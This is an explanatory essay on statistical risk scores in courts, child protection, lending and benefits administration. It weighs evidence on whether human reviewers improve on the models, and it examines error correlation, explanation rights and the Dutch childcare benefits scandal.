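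Privacy rules keep other facts out of models. Participants in the Dutch contest couldn't use medical treatments, prescriptions or healthcare costs, although some of these would probably have helped to predict births. But if the law keeps a fact out of a model because the fact is sensitive, a reviewer often shouldn't use it either. A loan officer who guesses an applicant's religion from a surname has information the model lacks, but the applicant would be better off if the officer didn't have it.

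### One hundred people with a missing fact

Meehl's professor is an unusually easy case. Anyone can see the plaster cast, doctors rarely disagree about whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg obviously makes it harder to go to the cinema. But a judge who thinks a defendant seems remorseful may be wrong about the remorse, and also about whether remorse makes a new arrest less likely.

Suppose a model gives 100 defendants a 30 percent risk of a new arrest. Twenty of them have a risk of 90 percent because of a fact that isn't recorded, such as having gone back to living with the people they committed their earlier crimes with. The other 80 have a risk of 15 percent. On average, 18 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 will have a new arrest, which makes 30 in total. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though none of the defendants has a 30 percent risk.

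A reviewer who always recognises the fact flags the 20 defendants who have it and is right about 18 of them, but misses the 12 new arrests among the other 80. A reviewer who reads the fact correctly only 70 percent of the time, whether or not the defendant has it, flags 14 of the 20 and, by mistake, 24 of the 80. On average, 12.6 of those 14 and 3.6 of those 24 will have a new arrest, or about 16 of the 38 people flagged.

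| Who gets flagged | Flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Missed arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, with a threshold of 25 percent | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| People chosen by a reviewer who is always right about the fact | 20 | 18 | 2 | 12 |
| People chosen by a reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time | 38 | 16 | 22 | 14 |
| The same number chosen at random | 38 | 11 | 27 | 19 |

The less accurate reviewer still does better than chance, but wrongly flags 11 times as many people as the accurate one and misses more arrests. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative, which is to follow the score and detain all 100 people. A 25 percent threshold implies a three-to-one ratio of benefit to harm, so detaining everyone is worth 3 × 30 − 70 = 20. The accurate reviewer's choices are worth 52 and the less accurate reviewer's about 27. The choices of a reviewer who is right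 60 percent of the time are worth about 18, so the court would do better by its own standard to detain everyone. A reviewer has to be right about 62 percent of the time to match that alternative.

The court could also start recording the fact. With enough cases, a model could then separate the 20 from the 80 as well as the best reviewer does, and irreducible error in this group would fall from 0.21 to 0.12. This is worth doing for a fact that comes up in one case in five and that a clerk can record reliably, but less so for broken legs or Lola's neighbour, which only a reviewer can realistically take into account.

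A fact the model lacks is therefore a reason for human review only if the reviewer can see that fact and interpret it well. The court in this example would have to test its reviewers to learn whether they are right more than 62 percent of the time.

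## Whether human reviewers supply what the model misses

Researchers have tested human reviewers in a few agencies and courts, with very different results. The most encouraging test is a randomised trial in a Colorado county that let child-protection workers see a risk score for some families but not for others. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed the 4,681 children involved, who appeared in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect between November 2020 and March 2022.

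### A trial in Colorado

Every weekday morning, teams of about five workers went through the new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. They had a tool that, like Allegheny County's, scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home, based mostly on the household's past dealings with the agency. The tool did not use the new allegation. The team read the allegation aloud first and could then choose to look up the score. The teams' notes record a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

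The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool's developers had. This is a better test than counting removals, because the agency doesn't decide which children are hospitalized for injuries. When teams lacked the score, children averaged 0.17 later hospital admissions for injuries. Access to the score reduced this by 21 percent, but the estimate is imprecise. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time.

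An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a drop that chance would produce a little under 5 percent of the time. The share of children with extreme values on the index fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 percent. Chance is a much less likely explanation for that drop, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. Differences in harm by ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to narrow, though the data are consistent with no change. The score probably protected some children, but it is hard to say how many.

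The teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score, and seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. But with the score, they chose different families. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it didn't. Children whose reports the teams dismissed also seemed to come to less harm afterwards when the team had the score.

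The teams' notes give some idea of how this happened. When the score was available, the teams mentioned siblings or custody more often and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior", though both increases were only about 4 percentage points. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. By summarizing the family's history, the score may have freed the team to ask what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that a reminder to consider that history would have worked as well as the score.

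It is harder to tell whether the teams improved on the algorithm, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. State law requires an investigation of some allegations and forbids it for others, regardless of the score. The researchers instead estimated how the control group would have fared under a hypothetical rule that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. If the workers had made the same choice as the rule, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. If only the workers had investigated, the researchers assumed that not investigating would have done no harm. If only the rule would have investigated, they subtracted a range of possible benefits from the child's actual harm.

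These assumptions favour the algorithm, yet teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule at realistic values for the benefit of an investigation. The difference was within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation, and a tie under assumptions this generous to the algorithm is some evidence for that. But the rule was a weak comparison. It relied on a summary of old records and ignored the allegation, so it lacked information the teams had, such as a report of a child's bruises. A model that could also read the allegation might do better, and the trial can't show whether the teams would add anything to it.

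Requiring an investigation for high scores probably wouldn't have helped much either. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams dismissed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the tool, but only 0.1 above when they did. Teams that could see the score were already finding most of the children whom a compulsory rule might have protected.

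### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

After its launch, Allegheny County's tool sometimes showed call screeners the wrong score. A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so scores could leave out part of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Most errors were small, but some changed whether the tool flagged a family as high-risk.

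Screeners investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports but 57 percent of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of those scored too low and 15 percent of the others.

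The screeners could do this because they heard the caller's account and could still look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study is therefore good evidence that people can compensate for broken data, but weaker evidence that they know things a working model would miss. Even so, more than half of the families flagged by mistake were still investigated, and below the highest scores the screeners showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Staff who have never worked without a score may catch fewer errors.

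### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

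To measure how well the judges predicted misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, without penalising lenient judges, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared that group with the 80 percent the algorithm rated safest. But the judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers could not observe whether those people would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. This is known as the selective labels problem.

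Angelova and colleagues got around this by relying on the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Of the defendants the algorithm would release, some judges released nearly all and others released fewer. If a judge had released all of them, the misconduct rate for the whole group could be observed directly. To estimate that rate, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where it gave a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. A judge who released the same share of defendants as the algorithm and had a misconduct rate of 16 percent therefore did 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. The researchers repeated the calculation at other cut-offs to match other judges' release rates.

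An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, although that estimate is less certain.

These results depend on the line. Without any assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. The researchers also tried a more cautious method, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and making best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse. Counting only violent crimes, or weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, gave similar results.

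The line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants, which is lower than the 15.9 percent among those the judges released. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, the people they jailed would have had a rate of only about 9 percent if released, which is surprising enough to justify some caution. The judges may have jailed the safer people, but the 14.7 percent figure has a standard error of one percentage point, and an error of that size would change the 9 percent by about six points.

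The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used other facts. The worse judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient when the report listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

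The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they dealt with someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear reaction. Most of these judges, like the less accurate reviewers in the example of 100 defendants, thus had facts that the model lacked but did not interpret them well enough to improve on it.

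### A randomised trial with one judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from the first randomised trial of pretrial risk scores with a real judge. The trial tested the PSA, the points table for pretrial risk, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes learned about the defendant's job or family from the defence lawyer.

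In the first 1,891 cases, the printout barely changed how strict the judge was. The judge required no money for release in 74.4 percent of cases with the printout and 74.8 percent of cases without it. There was weak evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

The judge could have been equally strict overall but better at choosing whom to release. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), using a slightly updated version of the data. They counted an error if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or did not require it from someone who then misbehaved. Nobody can observe the first kind of error directly, but randomisation allows a comparison of the two groups.

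Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge requires no bail from 750 of them. Of those 750, 120 misbehave in the group without the printout and 110 in the group with it. The groups are alike apart from the printout, so with it the judge must have required bail from 10 more of the people who would have misbehaved and 10 fewer of those who would not. That makes 20 fewer errors, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown. In the real data, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

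The scores alone seem to have done worse than the judge. This trial had no scores-only group either, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range for the error rate the scores would have had. For new violent crimes, even the low end of that range was higher than the judge's error rate. The scores' main fault was recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. A large language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judge.

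This looks like the opposite of the result in the mid-Atlantic city, but unlike the comparison by Angelova and colleagues, the Dane County comparison did not hold the release rate constant. The recommendations were for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 percent. The main comparison also gave both kinds of error equal weight, which by the usual threshold arithmetic justifies bail only for someone with at least a 50 percent chance of misbehaving. Few defendants are that risky, so a stricter decision-maker will tend to make more errors even if it ranks people well. The Dane County scores might have done better with a higher threshold for recommending bail, and the results come from only one judge.

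### Too much trust and too little

A reviewer can fail by trusting a model too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a fault because no warning appeared, and errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering a needless test because the software suggested it. People are more likely to rely too much on a system when tasks are complex or time is short, and less likely to when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

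The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if the system is more accurate than people. Seeing the same mistake repeatedly makes the aversion worse, and giving people some control over the output reduces it.

Researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks where the right answer already exists, such as diagnosing a cockpit fault, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where even an excellent model is often wrong. Risk scores are forecasts, so aversion is the more likely problem with them, and most of the evidence from courts fits this.

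Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this evidence and find that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They see no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. One of their main sources is Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of a Virginia tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges often rejected its recommendations, and its influence declined over time. If judges had followed it consistently, imprisonment would probably have fallen and reoffending would probably have risen slightly.

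According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), following the tool would have led to longer sentences for young people, and the Virginia judges partly prevented this by departing from it. But they also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score.

Pruss also interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania, where a sentencing tool came into use in July 2020. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could recall it changing a decision. Some distrusted such tools, but that was rarely their main reason for ignoring this one. After public criticism, the state had stopped the tool from showing risk scores, so judges saw only the words "Additional Information" if a defendant was at low or high risk. This was a suggestion to order a background report, which could take 60 days or more. The judges already had habits about when to order one. Several did not know where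 on the form the suggestion appeared, and one phoned a supervising judge to check whether the county used the tool.

Some of the judges had never noticed the advice, so it would be misleading to call all of this algorithm aversion. A high override rate can mean that people distrust a good model, that they have information the model lacks, or that they care about something other than the outcome it predicts. Judges do sometimes follow advice, as in Kentucky, where a recommendation backed by a new law changed many bail decisions.

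### What might explain the different results

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate two comparisons. People with a tool may do better than people without one and still do worse than the tool alone. That could be true of the mid-Atlantic judges, since Angelova and colleagues did not test how the judges would have decided without the algorithm.

| | Colorado teams | Allegheny screeners | Mid-Atlantic judges | Dane County judge |
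| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information beyond the score | The new allegation | The call and the correct records | Other facts in a written report | A police account, sometimes the lawyers' accounts |
| Who decides | About five people together | One screener, and a supervisor to dismiss flagged cases | One judge | One judge |
| With the tool, compared with people alone | Probably better | No randomised comparison | Not tested | No clear difference |
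| With the tool, compared with the tool alone | At least as good as a generous estimate | Not tested, but followed wrong scores less often | Worse for 90 percent of judges | Better, with the tool's own threshold |

The most convincing explanation for the rest is that the Colorado teams had information the model lacked. They knew what the caller had just reported, which was often the most important fact in the case. The agency had deliberately limited the model's inputs, partly to remind workers that their own expertise mattered. Grimon and Mills relate this to a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It suggests that people and algorithms are more likely to work well together when the people have more expertise in the task than the algorithm and know where they have the advantage.

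The mid-Atlantic judges had much less to add. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The video hearing usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions for the defendant. Prosecutors almost never attended, and the public defender provided only perfunctory information. Such a judge can't learn much about a defendant's new job or unstable home. Reviewers need time to learn such details. About a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and those were among the cases in which the score helped most.

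Understanding the model can't explain the difference by itself. The Colorado workers knew what information their tool used, but the mid-Atlantic judges had also been trained in how the scores worked and could see every factor. Feedback doesn't explain it well either, because it was poor in both places. The Colorado teams did not see children's hospital records. In the mid-Atlantic city, when someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the new case usually went to a different judge.

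Group discussion may have helped in Colorado, since one worker can notice what another overlooks. But every team used it, so the trial couldn't compare teams with individuals. Larger teams did not clearly reduce harm more than smaller ones, though they did seem to reduce some disparities more. The agency had not assigned team sizes at random, so that difference could have another cause.

The form of the advice may also matter. The Colorado tool gave a score but no recommendation, so workers could use the score as a reason to look more closely without having to accept or reject anything. The mid-Atlantic tool recommended release or detention. No study here has compared the two forms with the same people.

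Some people are also better at this than others. The mid-Atlantic judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for chance. A court could in principle let judges with good records override the algorithm freely and require the others to get a second opinion. But it would first have to persuade the judges to accept being ranked, and many of the individual estimates are too uncertain to rank them reliably. Years of experience did not predict who did well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

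Human review is most likely to improve decisions if reviewers can learn important facts that the model lacks, have time to consider them, and have shown that they interpret such facts well. An agency that gives reviewers only the model's inputs and three minutes per case has little reason to expect better decisions.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

The ideal experiment would assign similar cases at random to people alone, people with the tool, and the tool alone. It would include many decision-makers and measure an outcome the agency does not produce, as the Colorado trial did by using hospital records. Few courts would jail someone based on the tool's output alone, but they could learn most of what they need from the cases where a judge and the tool disagree.

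Suppose a court sets the tool's threshold so that it recommends jail for as many people as the judge does. The court follows the tool and the judge when they agree. If only the tool recommends jail, the court releases the person, as the judge decided, and observes what that person does. If only the judge recommends jail, the court releases the person in a random sample of cases and observes the same thing. If the released people whom only the tool recommended jailing behave worse than those whom only the judge did, the tool is choosing better, and if they behave better, the judge is.

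About 120 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between misconduct rates of 15 and 30 percent. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode a recommendation to release in roughly 3,800 cases over three and a half years, so releasing about one in 30 of those defendants would have supplied the second group. The experiment would put some of the public at risk, and a court might reasonably exclude defendants accused of the most serious violence, in which case the results would not cover them. But the experiment would not jail anyone the judge wanted to release.

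The same approach could test the competing explanations. A court could add a 20-minute interview with the defendant before the decision in randomly chosen cases. The Colorado agency could send some reports to a single worker instead of a team, or show some teams a reminder about family history in place of the score. Each experiment should run for several years because the Virginia tool's influence changed over time.

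Reviewers should also write down the facts behind each override, so that researchers can add those facts to the model and see whether it then performs as well as they do. If it does, the agency may need better records more than it needs reviewers. Angelova and colleagues tried something similar by training a model to imitate the better judges, using the algorithm's inputs and the other facts in the written reports. The judges still did better than the model, although the estimates are imprecise.

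## Error, appeal and responsibility when a score decides

If one bank wrongly refuses an applicant, they can try another, but that is much less likely to work if both banks use the same model. The model gets the same data, so the second bank sees the same low score and gives the same answer.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of the people who would have repaid, and 1,000 such people apply to all ten. The lenders make about 1,000 wrong refusals in total, whether or not they use the same model. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one lender refuses about 650 of these people, but the chance that all ten refuse any given person is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, all ten refuse the same 100 people and approve the other 900.

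Different people's mistakes are always partly related. If loan officers everywhere distrust the same accent, people who have it will struggle to get a loan at most banks. But officers also differ in experience and temperament, so a rejected applicant has some reason to try another bank.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have examined when such repeated errors are morally wrong. They first argue that a single employer who rejects you for an arbitrary reason usually doesn't wrong you. By "arbitrary" they mean that the selection method serves the employer's own aims badly, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. This is foolish, but employers don't owe it to applicants to run their businesses well. Rejecting someone because of their race, however, does wrong them, even if it is profitable.

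Creel and Hellman think that excluding someone needs a justification once one method spreads across a whole sector, because a person it misjudges may then be unable to find work or borrow money at all. An employer can offer the weak justification that the method helps the business if it finds good workers, but not if it is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman therefore object mainly to the scale of the exclusion, and suspect that even a sensible method may do too much harm if everyone uses it.

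Breaking up a dominant vendor might not solve the problem, because rival companies often train their models on the same data. Creel and Hellman instead suggest keeping a set of models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. Suppose ten people are well qualified for a type of job, and each of ten good models overlooks a different one of them. If every employer uses the same model, the same person is overlooked every time, whereas with random picks each of the ten is overlooked about one time in ten.

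A random draw spreads mistakes among different people without reducing their number. It also conflicts with the procedure that Roth and colleagues proved could reconcile two good models by correcting them where they disagree. Reconciled models make fewer mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones, so the people they still misjudge are more likely to be misjudged everywhere. A lender could reasonably correct its models first and draw at random only where the data can't show which model is right.

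Creel and Hellman's view of single arbitrary decisions is hard to accept for courts and public agencies, though they think it extends beyond hiring and lending. A defendant can't take the case to a rival court, so one arbitrary decision can do all the harm. A random draw would also be as hard to defend there as a lottery for bail.

Once somebody finds a shared fault, the vendor can correct it for everyone, whereas nobody can correct the habits of 1,000 loan officers all at once. But somebody has to find it first, and the people it harms need a way to report it.

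### Arguing with a correlation

A person who is given a reason for a decision can answer it. A driver suspended for a needless detour, for example, can show that the police had closed the usual road. But if a model marks a benefit claim as risky partly because the family lives more than 10 kilometres from the nursery, the parents can only check the distance. If it is correct, they have nothing to disprove. They may have an excellent reason for using that nursery, but it would not refute the score, because the distance counted against them only because claims with long distances had contained more errors.

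The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what people in this position can demand. It concerned the customer, called CK in the court papers, who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. When she asked for an explanation, the agency supplied a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which could hardly explain the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had told her too little. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her no further information.

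CK challenged the city's decision, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, its formula and the value it had given her on each factor. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The Court of Justice concluded that people need an explanation of an automated decision mainly so that they can give their view of it and contest it. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is therefore enough. CK must be able to understand which of her data counted, and the agency can't refuse to explain this on the grounds that its method is complicated. One acceptable way might be to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If the agency had rated her worse than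 it told her, it must explain the difference too. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally let trade secrets override the right to this information.

CK's right applies only if the decision counts as automated, so an employee's involvement may remove it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because it also covers decisions made by a human. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the person affected can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

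A bank therefore can't avoid Article 86 by having an employee sign off on the decision. But the duty to explain the decision falls on the bank, which may know little about a score it bought from someone else. The Act's rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas don't apply until December 2027, so a court probably won't decide for some time how much the bank has to find out about the score.

### What an explanation can leave out

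An explanation can be true and still leave out the factor most worth contesting. Suppose a lender approves people who have at least 60 points, and an applicant has 54. A higher income would have added 7 points, and a different postcode 8. The lender can truthfully say that a higher income would have changed the result, without mentioning the postcode. The applicant then learns how to do better next time, but not that the lender lowers the score of everyone in the neighbourhood. The Court's requirement that people understand which of their data affected the result should prevent this, if someone enforces it.

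Software that explains a complex model's score often fits a simpler model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case, and the simpler model can be wrong about which facts mattered. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should instead use models that people can read directly. A points table such as the PSA needs no separate explanation, because a defence lawyer can add up the points.

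Even an accurate explanation doesn't show that a fact should count against someone. Creel and Hellman point out that explanations can also expose a forbidden factor such as race, show people what to improve, and reveal mistakes in the data, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. These are good reasons to require explanations, but none of these uses helps the parents who live 11 kilometres from the nursery and whose data are correct. They need someone to examine whether that distance should count against them.

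The reasons people give aren't always reliable either. A judge can give a respectable reason that wasn't the real one, but an appeal court can still check whether the stated reason is true and whether it supports the decision.

### The person nearest the failure

When a decision signed by a person turns out badly, people usually blame that person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

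One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, but chose not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers still reported that the main cause was human error, meaning error by the operators.

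In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's software was in control. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

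Operators don't always take the blame. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The press didn't report the accidents until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The paper is about public blame, which can influence legal liability but isn't the same thing.

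Suppose a family's score is too low because some of the county's records failed to load. A child protection call screener dismisses the report, and the child is later badly hurt. Journalists will find the screener's name on the file, but probably not the name of whoever maintained the database. The screener should answer for what they could have noticed, such as a caller's account that didn't fit the score. The officials who set the threshold should answer for it, and managers for a workload that left no time to check.

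People can also use this reasoning to excuse too much. A judge who has an hour, a full file and the authority to disagree, but signs without reading, is negligent.

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the news site *Local Call* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to score people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and to mark individuals for bombing. Unnamed intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using an artificial-intelligence system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the check was too short to make the decision a human one in any useful sense,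 and the person marked had no way to appeal. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so parents sometimes have to return money. From 2011 the benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, focused increasingly on fraud. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

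The finance ministry described the office's risk model in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new and changed claims each month from 0 to 1 for the risk that they contained a mistake. It was trained on earlier claims that staff had found correct or incorrect. Its inputs included income, the number of children, the distance to the nursery and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. More than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Each month, staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

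These reviewers knew neither the score nor why the model had selected a claim. This prevented automation bias towards a particular number, but it also kept them from telling parents what had looked wrong. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked for documents if they found a problem. If the parents didn't send the documents, or the office failed to record them properly, the parents could lose money they were entitled to.

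Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a family's benefits were suspended as soon as the model selected them. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance, new claimants waited for payment, sometimes for several months, while existing claimants kept receiving their old amount and waited only for an increase. The ministry's account is closer to the findings of the Dutch data-protection authority, which also describes delayed payments.

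The worst consequences came from the law and the way the office applied it. If a signature was missing or parents were late paying their own share of the costs, the office could demand back everything it had paid. For example, a family that received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of its own share could have to repay the full €12,000, while under a proportionate rule it might have owed a few hundred euros. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more.

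Reviewers could also label a parent a fraudster for even a small mistake. If that parent owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in instalments. This rule involved no prediction, but it was closer to an automated verdict than anything the model did.

Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. By the time of Amnesty's report, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent the office had wrongly accused of fraud.

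The data-protection authority had published its findings in July 2020, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). It held that using nationality in the model was unlawful, because the office could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because nothing justified the difference in treatment. It reached the same conclusions about officials' separate use of nationality to search for organised fraud. The office had also unlawfully kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the model never used. According to the tax publisher Nextens, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million and considered the breaches especially serious because citizens can't choose whether to deal with the government.

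| What happened to families | Main cause |
| --- | --- |
| Staff checked their claims | The model, or officials' own searches for organised fraud |
| They waited for a payment or an increase | Selection by the model, followed by slow reviews |
| They had to repay everything after a small mistake | The law and the office's strict reading of it |
| They could not repay in instalments | The €3,000 rule |
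| Nobody told them what was wrong | Reviewers did not know why the model had chosen a claim, and the office refused to clarify its decisions |

If the office had chosen claims at random, a missing signature would have cost a family just as much, but the families it checked would have been more typical. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring claims, households with incomes below €20,000, single parents and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. The ministry attributed this partly to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. The model thus helped direct a very harsh law at people who could least afford it. It is unclear how many of the victims the model had selected, and Amnesty doesn't attribute all the harm to discrimination. Under a milder law, most selected families would have faced a delay and perhaps a small correction.

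The blame reached the cabinet, so the reviewers did not become a moral crumple zone. That fits Elish's view that operators are less exposed to blame when the facts emerge slowly. The office tested its next model on 500 housing-benefit claims in 2021. This model showed reviewers why it had selected a claim so that they could tell the claimant.

### Officials without a model

Officials at the same office also treated people unfairly without using the model. According to Amnesty International, a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The model also used nationality, but combined it with dozens of other facts.

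There was also better evidence of how the model used nationality than of how officials did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards, from March 2016 to April 2019, which listed the model's factors and the points for each. They showed that the model had used nationality and that the office had removed it by October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict mistakes. In 2013 officials had ordered monthly lists of all claimants' nationalities, but staff later deleted the results, so the authority couldn't establish whether anyone had produced the lists every month or what officials had done with them.

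The tax authority told the regulator in 2017 that it didn't use nationality to choose whom to check more closely. The head of the benefits office corrected this in 2019, and the scorecards made the correction easy to verify. But software doesn't guarantee good records. The office had not documented the model's training before March 2016.

Appeals could help show whether models or officials make more mistakes, but reversal rates are easy to misread. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 people appeal and 400 win. The reversal rate is 40 percent, but the share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If the appeal body was always right, at least 4 percent of all refusals were wrong, but nobody can tell from the appeals how many of the 9,000 refusals that went unappealed were also wrong.

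A low reversal rate can be just as misleading. People find it hard to argue against a decision if nobody tells them the reason. Judges also decide appeals by their own reading of the law. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the benefits office's all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so parents lost cases they should have won.

The agency would learn more by re-examining a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. Reviewers who had all the facts, but didn't know the score or the original decision, could decide 300 of these cases again. If they found 24 mistakes, or 8 percent, the agency could estimate that 720 of the 9,000 uncontested refusals were wrong. Adding the successful appeals would bring the total to 1,120 wrong refusals, or about 11 percent of all refusals. The sample is small, so the true rate among uncontested refusals could easily be anywhere from 5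 to 11 percent. Reviewing similar claims that staff decided without a model in the same way would give a fair comparison, especially if the reviewers also checked a sample of approvals.

The agency should also record why each overturned decision was wrong. If 300 of the 400 successful appeals involved the same out-of-date database, the agency could reopen every refusal that relied on that database, including those of people who never appealed.
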